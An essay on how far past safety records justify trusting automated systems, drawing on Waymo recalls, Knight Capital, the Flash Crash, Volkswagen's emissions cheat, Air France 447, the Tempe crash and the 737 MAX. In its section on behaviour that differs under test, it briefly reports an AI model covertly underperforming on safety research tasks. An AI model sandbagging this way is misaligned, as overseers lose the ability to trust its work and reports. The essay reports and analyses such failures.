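The second row is good evidence that Waymo cars injure fewer cyclists per mile than average human drivers do. A cyclist can't use it to work out her risk each time one of the cars overtakes her, because nobody has published how often the cars meet cyclists. It is also weak evidence about serious injuries, since there were only about three serious crashes of all types.

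The evidence about passengers is less direct. Federal reports give the worst injury in a crash without saying who suffered it, and some of the miles were driven with no one in the car, so the published figures contain no injury rate for passengers. Airbag deployments give some indication of their risk. The rate of crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo car was 95 per cent below the benchmark, compared with 82 per cent below for crashes that set one off in any vehicle. When a crash involving a Waymo car sets off an airbag, the airbag is usually in the other vehicle.

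People driving behind the taxis benefit least. Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. IIHS found that the taxis ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but that other vehicles ran into the taxis only 40 per cent less often. Drivers may be following too closely, or the taxis may sometimes brake when a person would not. The counts alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but they suggest that Waymo's customers have gained more than some of the people around them.

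For smaller groups, even 271 million miles may contain almost no information. Suppose that one in a hundred injured pedestrians uses a wheelchair. Human drivers would then have had about one injury crash with a wheelchair user over Waymo's whole distance. If Waymo's cars had none, that would be very weak evidence of safety, because cars as dangerous as human drivers would also have none 39 per cent of the time. Cars three times as dangerous would have none 6 per cent of the time. Waymo also had to recall its software over how its cars behaved around school buses, even though its overall record was excellent. A wheelchair user would learn more from a few thousand test crossings after dark by people in wheelchairs, with a reviewer counting every miss, than from another 100 million miles of ordinary driving.

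## Whether a good record survives changes in software and conditions

Waymo's 271 million miles are good evidence about next year only if next year's cars and streets resemble last year's in the ways that affect safety. Replacing the software that controls the brakes would be a relevant change, and so might the first snow in a city where the cars have only driven in the dry. Any argument from a past record must also assume that the system and its surroundings will stay the same in the ways that matter, and no number of past miles can establish that.

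Waymo updates its software regularly, so its total mileage comes from many versions. Suppose a cautious pedestrian counted only the miles driven by the current version. Over the distance Waymo has driven, human drivers would have had about one serious crash every 4.7 million miles. By the rule of three, a new version would need 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers, which would take about four weeks at the fleet's pace in early 2026. To show from a clean record alone that its rate was 95 per cent lower than theirs, it would need 280 million miles, or a year and a half, and Waymo would probably have replaced it long before then.

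She needn't be that strict, because most updates presumably leave most of the program alone. But some do harm, and she can estimate how often in the way that Littlewood and Strigini estimated whether a company's next system would meet its target. If she starts with no opinion and n updates in a row have done no harm, then:

P(the next m updates do no harm) = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

After 50 harmless software updates, a company that issues one every two weeks has only a 66 per cent chance of getting through the next year without a harmful one. Knowing how carefully the company works could make someone more confident, but they would have to learn that from something other than its vehicles' mileage.

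### A fault that arrived with an update

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release dated 20 August. The software had long contained instructions to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, which sometimes led it to classify a waiting car as blocking the school bus. Testing either the instructions or the new predictions alone might not have revealed the problem.

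Waymo had installed the release widely by mid-September, and the first incident it knows of happened on 22 September. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the fault. When the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October, it judged that similar earlier incidents were likely, partly because the cars had passed 100 million miles in July. If Waymo's account is right, those miles were irrelevant to this fault because the cars had driven them on software that didn't have it.

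Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a software fix to stop its vehicles from illegally passing school buses, and on 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. It reported no collisions. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) says the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

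One later incident had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026. The car then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The system being judged therefore includes the remote staff, and it changes when the company hires, retrains or overworks them.

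On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The fix therefore did not end the problem, but it may still have helped. The fix came only about two months after the faulty release was widely installed, whereas nearly a year had passed since the fix, with the cars driving more miles each week. If they drove eight times as far after the fix as in those two months, equal numbers of incidents before and after would mean that incidents per mile had fallen by seven-eighths.

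Outsiders cannot do this calculation properly. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA's filing withholds the total number of incidents as confidential. It also quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but a parent at a bus stop would also need to know how many stopped school buses the cars have encountered.

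### New roads

In November 2025 Waymo began taking some riders onto motorways in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes motorways, so its impressive figures were weak evidence of how its cars would perform there.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes five incidents in Phoenix on 19 April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or had failed to recognise the roadworks. Waymo restricted motorway driving, updated the software in June and began to return to motorways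 on 25 June.

The problem came back. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of the cars entered an active closure on Highway 101, and that California barred Waymo from its motorways starting 11 November. The company then stopped driving on motorways nationwide. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo filed another recall over closed lanes on 19 November without a remedy ready. Waymo says that no car hit anything and nobody was hurt in these incidents.

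Waymo's good figures for pedestrians on city streets are almost no help in estimating the risk its cars pose to a road worker behind cones. Conditions can also change overnight while the software stays the same. A car might drive safely along a lane every day for a month, then encounter a road crew working there the next day.

### One fault in thousands of copies

The rule of three assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Seven cars making the same kind of mistake on one day violates that assumption. Human drivers also share weaknesses, such as tiredness at the end of a night shift, but they don't all develop a new one in the same week. When every car runs the same program, a new fault can cause many failures close together after a long period without any. That period may also be less informative than it looks, because a thousand cars passing the same empty junction in the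 same weather are closer to one test than to a thousand.

The Airbus A320 recall of late 2025 involved far more people. On 30 October, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on, the crew diverted to Tampa, and some of the people on board went to hospital. On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on, and that about 6,000 A320-family aircraft might be affected. EASA ordered airlines to fix the affected computers before the aircraft carried passengers again. On most of the aircraft, engineers only had to reinstall an earlier version of the software, which suggests that an update had introduced the weakness. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix. Airbus's announcement did not change the ten years of accident rates that had reassured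 David, the passenger.

A shared fault may not cause failures everywhere at once. The seven Waymo cars met similar conditions on the same day, whereas radiation might corrupt the data on one aircraft and leave thousands of others unharmed. Airbus therefore had time to act after a single incident. An advantage of shared software is that engineers can correct a fault in every aircraft within days of finding it, which isn't possible with tiredness in human drivers.

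### Knight Capital's unused code

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock markets, described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

1. Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old function in it, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded so far and stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order.
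2. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked his work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.
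5. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the switch reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million executions, involving over 397 million shares in 154 companies. Staff had a chance to prevent this, because from about 8:01 that morning an internal system had sent them 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

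Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse because those servers still held Power Peg, which could not handle the incoming orders and now started running there too. Airbus also went back to older software, successfully. Going back is safe only if the old version can handle current inputs.

Knight's router had normally handled at least 1 per cent of all trading in listed American shares. Years of that trading provided no evidence about Power Peg, because none of it had used that code. An operating record covers only the parts of a program that ran, and an outsider usually cannot know which parts those were.

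The error also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. A saver whose pension fund bought one of those shares that morning would not have known that a missed server had helped set the price.

### Programs that set each other off

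The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 happened without such a blunder. Ordinary trading programs combined to cause it, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the findings to September 2010.

WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarises their account. A large investor wanted to protect its shareholdings by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures whose price follows an index of large American companies. It used a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts for about nine minutes. They then sold aggressively for three minutes, which raised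 the trading volume and made the investor's program sell faster.

With too few other buyers, the high-frequency programs mostly traded contracts with each other for about a minute and a half. The joint report found that in one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Trading volume was very high, although hardly anyone wanted to hold the contracts. An automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to recover.

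Meanwhile the trouble had spread to shares. Many firms' programs had limits that made them hold back when prices moved too sharply. Once they did, the only prices left for some orders were stub quotes, placeholders at which nobody expects to trade. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for $100,000. Many of the roughly 8,000 listed shares and funds fell 5 to 15 per cent, and most recovered the same afternoon.

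The investor's program apparently followed its instructions exactly. Selling a fixed share of the volume is sensible on a normal day, when high volume usually means plenty of people are willing to buy. On 6 May, part of the volume came from programs reacting to the selling. Neither a record of the program's behaviour on calm days nor a test of the program by itself could have revealed this. In a similar sale within the previous 12 months, the investor had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, using methods that took the price into account.

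The same could happen on a small scale in traffic. Driverless taxis from two companies might both have excellent records and still block a narrow street because each waits for the other to go first. The more such systems share a market or a road, the less their individual records help predict what they will do together.

### Behaviour that differs under test

A good test record may not carry over to ordinary use if the system behaves differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. Nobody steers during such a test, because the car's wheels turn on rollers. The software ran the emission controls fully during tests but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The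 US Environmental Protection Agency made this public in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

The laboratories had measured correctly, but a dirty car would have passed as well as a clean one, so the result has a weight close to zero on Bloomfield and Rushby's measure. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by fitting portable equipment to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The people breathing the fumes could not have found it and, like a pedestrian in front of a taxi, had no choice about being exposed.

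A similar difference may arise without anyone programming it. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

Records from real use are much less exposed to this problem than test results, since the conditions are the ones that matter.

### Staged release and limits on use

One way engineers limit the damage from a change is to install a new version on a few machines before the rest. If 100 taxis each drive 900 miles a week, they cover 90,000 miles, so a week without failures makes it unlikely that the new version fails more than once in 30,000 miles. A staged release will therefore catch a common fault quickly, but it will probably miss one that appears once in a million miles. A fleet driving 3.5 million miles a week would encounter that fault three or four times in the first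 week after full installation.

To reveal a fault, a staged release must also include the conditions that trigger it. Knight released its new code in stages, starting on 27 July with a few servers at a time. But the orders that could start Power Peg didn't arrive until the exchange's programme began on 1 August, so the stages gave no warning. Waymo's August release took about four weeks to spread through the fleet, and the company knows of no school-bus incident from that period.

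Operators can also keep a record relevant by staying within the conditions in which they earned it. A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, which may include types of road, areas, speeds and weather. Waymo narrowed this domain when it found that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it was still developing a permanent remedy, and every affected car had these changes by 20 April 2026.

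The conditions in which a system is permitted to operate can expand faster than the evidence supporting them. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) applies the same description of permitted conditions to two vehicle models, the Jaguar I-PACE and the Ojai. That may well be justified, but a reviewer would want to know how much of the Jaguar's record applies to a vehicle with a different body and brakes.

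A limit also works only if the car, or someone watching it, recognises when the car has reached the limit. The cars that drove between the cones had failed to recognise the roadworks, so they couldn't have obeyed a rule against entering them. Waymo's June remedy therefore included better ways to identify planned roadworks in advance, as well as new software, but the November incidents suggest that this was not enough.

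### Automatic halts and re-testing

An automatic halt doesn't require anyone to foresee the fault. Knight could have compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it, and stopped the router when they no longer matched, whatever the cause. Instead, the unexplained trades piled up in an account with a $2 million limit that no control enforced. Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

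Halts can do harm too. On 6 May 2010, limits inside individual firms' programs stopped them from trading, which protected the firms but removed buyers from a falling market. That was not safe for savers whose funds were selling. The pause at the Chicago exchange helped because it stopped everyone at once. After the crash, the SEC worked with the exchanges on pauses that would apply to an individual stock across the market whenever its price moved too far.

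The other precaution is to re-test the whole system after every change, including the parts nobody meant to change. The SEC concluded that a written rule requiring Knight to re-test Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the fault seven years before it did any damage. Re-testing costs far less than the $460 million Knight lost, and there is no good reason to skip it. But engineers re-test only the cases they have thought of. Waymo, for example, validated its school-bus fix before installing it, and incidents continued.

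Companies may also learn too little from each failure. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks kept using weekend test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a checklist item, but did not examine whether its other systems could send wrong orders for other reasons. The SEC criticised it for preventing only a repeat of the same problem.

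An operator that wants its older miles to count could publish what each release changed, along with the failures and miles driven since that release, broken down by road type. A reviewer could then discard the miles that a change had made irrelevant. For example, to assess the risk to a child getting off a school bus in late September 2025, the reviewer would have discarded the first 100 million miles.

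## Whether supervisors, makers and regulators can protect the people affected

A parent at a bus stop cannot sort Waymo's miles by software release, and an airline passenger cannot test an airspeed probe. Someone with better access has to make these checks for them. That could be the system's supervisor, its maker or the regulator that allows it to operate. Philosophers who think trust is properly placed in people would also direct the parent to these three. But she needs grounds for trusting them too, and in several well-documented accidents, supervisors, makers or regulators missed the danger or did not act on it.

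### What automation leaves to the supervisor

Many passengers are calmer about an autopilot because two pilots are watching it. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and flight decks, gives reasons to doubt that such supervision is enough. Engineers may automate a job because they consider people unreliable, yet they leave those people the tasks nobody knew how to automate, along with the duty to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The supervisor therefore has to handle the hardest moments of the job, which are also the ones they have practised least.

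Manual skill fades without use. An experienced plant worker changes a setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct, as may an experienced worker who has spent years only watching a screen. Knowledge of how to handle unusual faults fades too, because people remember what they use and learn it properly only by seeing the results of their own decisions. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later recruits would never acquire those skills.

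A supervisor also needs to know what the process is doing when she takes over. Workers who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. A supervisor who has to respond to an alarm within seconds has no time for this. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so she needs more skill than usual, although she is likely to have less.

Automated systems are hard to supervise. Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for a person to check a computer's decisions in real time if engineers installed the computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person.

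She ended her discussion of training by suggesting that the most successful automation may need the most spending on human practice. If a car needs its driver's help once every 100,000 miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to step in about once every eight years, probably without warning.

### Complacency

Researchers call it "complacency" when people check a machine too little because it seems to be working. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured its effects on 40 people using a desktop flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions each. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed.

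For some participants, the automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures. Some of them had a routine that was consistently poor, so predictability seems to reduce attention even when the automation isn't very good.

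When participants only had to monitor, they caught the failures very efficiently. That seems to contradict Bainbridge, but the sessions were short and included failures, whereas a pilot may go years without an autopilot failure. The result still suggests that giving a supervisor other duties makes her more likely to miss a failure.

Drivers have similar trouble. In another experiment, people spent 40 minutes in a simulated, partly automated car, watching for hazards that the automation might mishandle. They got worse at detecting hazards as the drive went on and when the monitoring was more demanding. They also reported a high workload and stress, so relaxing too much does not fully explain their lapses. Telling such drivers to try harder would probably not help for long.

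### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board when ice crystals apparently blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because the airspeed readings no longer agreed. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand, at night, in turbulence and at high altitude.

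The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a continuous warning began to sound because the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but he kept raising it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, when the aircraft was already falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. The recordings stopped less than three minutes later, and nobody survived.

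At first, none of the speed displays was wrong for much more than a minute, and the crew had a procedure for such a fault, based on setting a safe nose angle and engine power. But neither co-pilot had practised that procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude. Autopilots normally fly that part of the journey, so the pilots had little experience of the manual flying they had to do once the autopilot disconnected.

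The stall warning also misled them. It depended on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The designers had made the system reject this measurement when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the system accepted the measurement again and the warning restarted. At least twice, he apparently responded by raising the nose. This design went against Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should "fail obviously".

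The co-pilots could have prevented the crash, but so could the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings before and had often failed to apply the procedure, but none had strayed badly off course, so these organisations thought the procedure was controlling the risk. The aircraft's safety assessment had classed the loss of airspeed readings as "major", two levels below catastrophic, on the assumption that pilots would diagnose it quickly. Airbus and Air France had decided to replace the type of probe involved, and Air France modified its first aircraft two days before the crash. EASA had examined the icing problem and confirmed it was serious, but had not made the replacement compulsory.

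In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Airways reports that the court thought they could have prevented the accident by dealing sooner with known risks, including probe icing and poor pilot training. The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, less than €1,000 for each person who died. A lower court had acquitted them in 2023, and both said they would appeal again, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

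### The test driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash.

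The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the collision, when the car was about 110 metres away. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it never registered that she was crossing. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from marked crossings. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and their drivers had occasionally encountered people crossing this way.

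The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles an hour. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, to allow for false alarms and give the driver a chance to act. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

The driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked down for nearly a third of the trip. She looked up about a second before the collision and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped before reaching the woman by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the software's first detection. It therefore named the driver's distraction as the probable cause.

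Supervision could have worked in Tempe, but Uber had made that much less likely. It had removed one of the two people in each car, leaving the other to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency in a similar arrangement. Uber also rarely reviewed the recordings from the camera pointed at each driver.

Uber had also switched off a simple backup, the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because that system's radar might have interfered with Uber's own. When a British research centre recreated the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that both systems could run together.

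Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Bainbridge's advice for failures that develop within a few seconds was to install a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system. A taxi's failure to notice a pedestrian develops that quickly, so an inattentive supervisor should never be her only protection. Distance can also limit what a supervisor knows. The remote worker who wrongly told a Waymo car that the school bus had no active signals probably knew even less about the scene than someone in the driver's seat would have.

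### The Boeing 737 MAX

Makers have some advantages over supervisors. They know how the system works, have time to think, and can correct a fault in every copy. Boeing had all of these advantages with the 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down, so that the aircraft handled like an older 737. Airlines could then move their existing 737 pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required that training.

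The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor read much too high, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. If the pilots corrected this, MCAS could push the nose down again a few seconds later. FAA rules do not generally allow a single fault to cause a catastrophe, but Boeing had not classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within seconds. The design's safety therefore depended on the same kind of assumption about pilots that failed on Air France 447, and Boeing had not told these pilots that MCAS existed.

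The FAA did not know enough about MCAS either. Boeing first intended the system for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and later extended it to low speeds. The appeals court ruling *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) recounts the US Justice Department's allegation that two Boeing employees intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility for this in 2021, though a jury acquitted the one employee the department prosecuted. The FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed left MCAS out of their report, and Boeing left it out of its pilot manuals.

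The FAA also left much of the MAX's certification work, including work on MCAS, to engineers employed by Boeing. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 shortly after takeoff from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing and the FAA then told pilots how to respond to such a fault, and the FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

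On 10 March 2019 MCAS activated wrongly on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The pilots switched off the motor that moved the tail, as the new instructions required, but could not bring the nose up enough by hand. All 157 people on board died, which brought the total for the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China and the European Union had done so. Boeing eventually made MCAS compare both sensors and stopped it from activating repeatedly, neither of which required new technology.

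### What the families obtained

The families of the dead tried to have a court examine Boeing's conduct. In February 2020 the Justice Department wrongly told their representative that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, an error it later blamed on a miscommunication. In January 2021 it charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States and filed an agreement the same day to defer the prosecution. A judge ruled in 2023 that the department had violated the families' right to confer with prosecutors beforehand, but left the agreement in place.

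In May 2024 the department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud. A new deal would have required Boeing to plead guilty, but the judge did not approve it, Fortune (2025) reports. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute Boeing if the company paid $1.1 billion and took remedial measures. The judge dismissed the charge that November. According to ArcaMax, he warned that the deal would not ensure the safety of the flying public, but said the case law did not let him refuse merely because he disagreed with the government.

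The Fifth Circuit ruled against the families again on 31 March 2026. It held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot, because the agreement no longer bound anyone once Boeing had broken it. It also held that the department had consulted the families adequately about the new deal, and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. The same court had called their challenge premature in 2023, and in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer complained that the court had now rejected it for coming too late. In April the families asked the full court to review the decision, as Chiem reported in *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* (2026).

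The families did better in the civil courts. Boeing settled more than 90 per cent of the lawsuits, according to The Fiji Times' *Boeing ordered to pay more than $28 million to 737 MAX crash*. In November 2025, the first jury to reach a verdict awarded more than $28 million to the family of Shikha Garg, as ch-aviation reports. A second jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Another awarded $29 million to Naoise Connolly Ryan, who lost her husband and whose name is on the Fifth Circuit ruling, according to News Central TV's *Chicago Jury Awards $29 Million for Boeing Crash*.

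Compensation was easier to get than a public examination of what Boeing had done. Before one case settled in 2024, a person familiar with it said the trial would cover only damages and include no evidence about Boeing's liability (Fortune, 2024).

### Approval before use and recalls afterwards

Aviation authorities approve an aircraft before it carries passengers. Outsiders can look up whether an aircraft is certified, what the rules required, and which repairs the authority has since ordered. They usually cannot read the manufacturer's safety assessments, so nobody outside Boeing and the FAA was well placed to object that MCAS relied on one sensor.

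Regulators continue to oversee aircraft in service, but they may inspect only a small share of flights. Before the Air France crash, the French authority inspected about 80 of the airline's 350,000 flights a year, or roughly one in every 4,000. A small airline with five long-haul aircraft could expect an inspection on about one in every 1,000 flights. Crews also knew what the inspectors wanted to see and generally behaved that way during inspections.

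In the United States, by contrast, car manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. NHTSA can then investigate a suspected defect and require a recall. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA make companies submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary, before testing automated cars on public roads, and that NHTSA evaluate those assessments. More than five years later, NHTSA proposed a review programme, AV STEP, that was also voluntary.

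In November 2026 the US federal government still oversaw driverless cars mainly through crash reports, investigations and recalls, as it did with Waymo's faults around school buses and on motorways. Outsiders can read many of the resulting documents, which often describe what went wrong in more detail than a certificate would. But the documents often omit the mileage, and the evidence comes only after the cars have been on the road.

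States can require more than the federal government does, so a pedestrian's protection depends partly on which state she lives in. Arizona had no safety-focused approval process when Uber's car killed the woman in Tempe, and still had none when the NTSB reported 20 months later. California had the power to bar Waymo from its motorways and used it before anyone was hurt.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, combines approval before use with monitoring afterwards. The transport secretary can authorise a car for self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without someone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A company therefore cannot make up for unsafe software by seating someone like the Tempe driver behind the wheel. The car may signal for a person on board to take over, but it must give her enough time to do so and deal safely with the situation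 if she doesn't respond.

The Act also requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, the benchmark in Waymo's comparison. A named company is responsible for how each authorised car drives, and commits an offence if it withholds or falsifies important safety information. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and inspectors can investigate incidents without assigning blame.

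| Approach | Who decides before use | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft certification | The aviation authority, with some of the manufacturer's employees acting for it | Certificates, ordered repairs and accident reports, but seldom the safety assessments |
| US rules for road vehicles | The manufacturer, though some states also require permits | Recall documents and crash reports, but often not the mileage |
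| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | The transport secretary | The safety principles and the government's reports on how authorised cars perform, but not necessarily a company's safety case |

On paper, the British approach protects pedestrians best of the three, because it allows a car to be refused before it reaches them and withdrawn later. But it has almost no track record, and the FAA's rules also looked strong on paper before the 737 MAX crashes. In 2025 the British government said it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with small pilot services from spring 2026.

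### When trust by proxy is warranted

The passenger Elif was calm because the aviation authority had certified the autopilot. That trust was warranted only if the authority would have refused to certify a worse one. An authority is more likely to refuse if it is independent of the company that profits from the system, has access to the evidence that would reveal a fault, can stop the system, and faces consequences if it is wrong. The same conditions apply to a supervisor or a maker, although a maker can never be fully independent of its own profits.

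| Case | Protector | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | The pilots | Access to evidence, because the speeds were wrong and the stall warning stopped during the stall |
| Air France 447 | EASA | Power to stop the system, which it did not use to require new probes |
| Tempe | The test driver | A cost for being wrong, since Uber rarely checked whether its drivers were watching the road |
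| Tempe | Uber | Independence, because it judged the safety of its own tests |
| Tempe | Arizona | Access to evidence, because it did not ask for a safety plan before allowing the tests |
| 737 MAX | Boeing | Independence, because it stood to lose money if pilots needed more training |
| 737 MAX | The FAA | Independence and access to evidence before the first crash, and use of its power to stop the system after it |

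Power does little to protect the people affected if whoever holds it is reluctant to use it. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had evidence of the fault, an estimate of future crashes and the authority to ground the MAX, but it relied on pilots to manage the risk for another four months. Grounding an airliner is expensive and embarrassing for the regulator that certified it. The NTSB, by contrast, is independent and gets excellent evidence, but it can only make recommendations, which Arizona and NHTSA were free to ignore.

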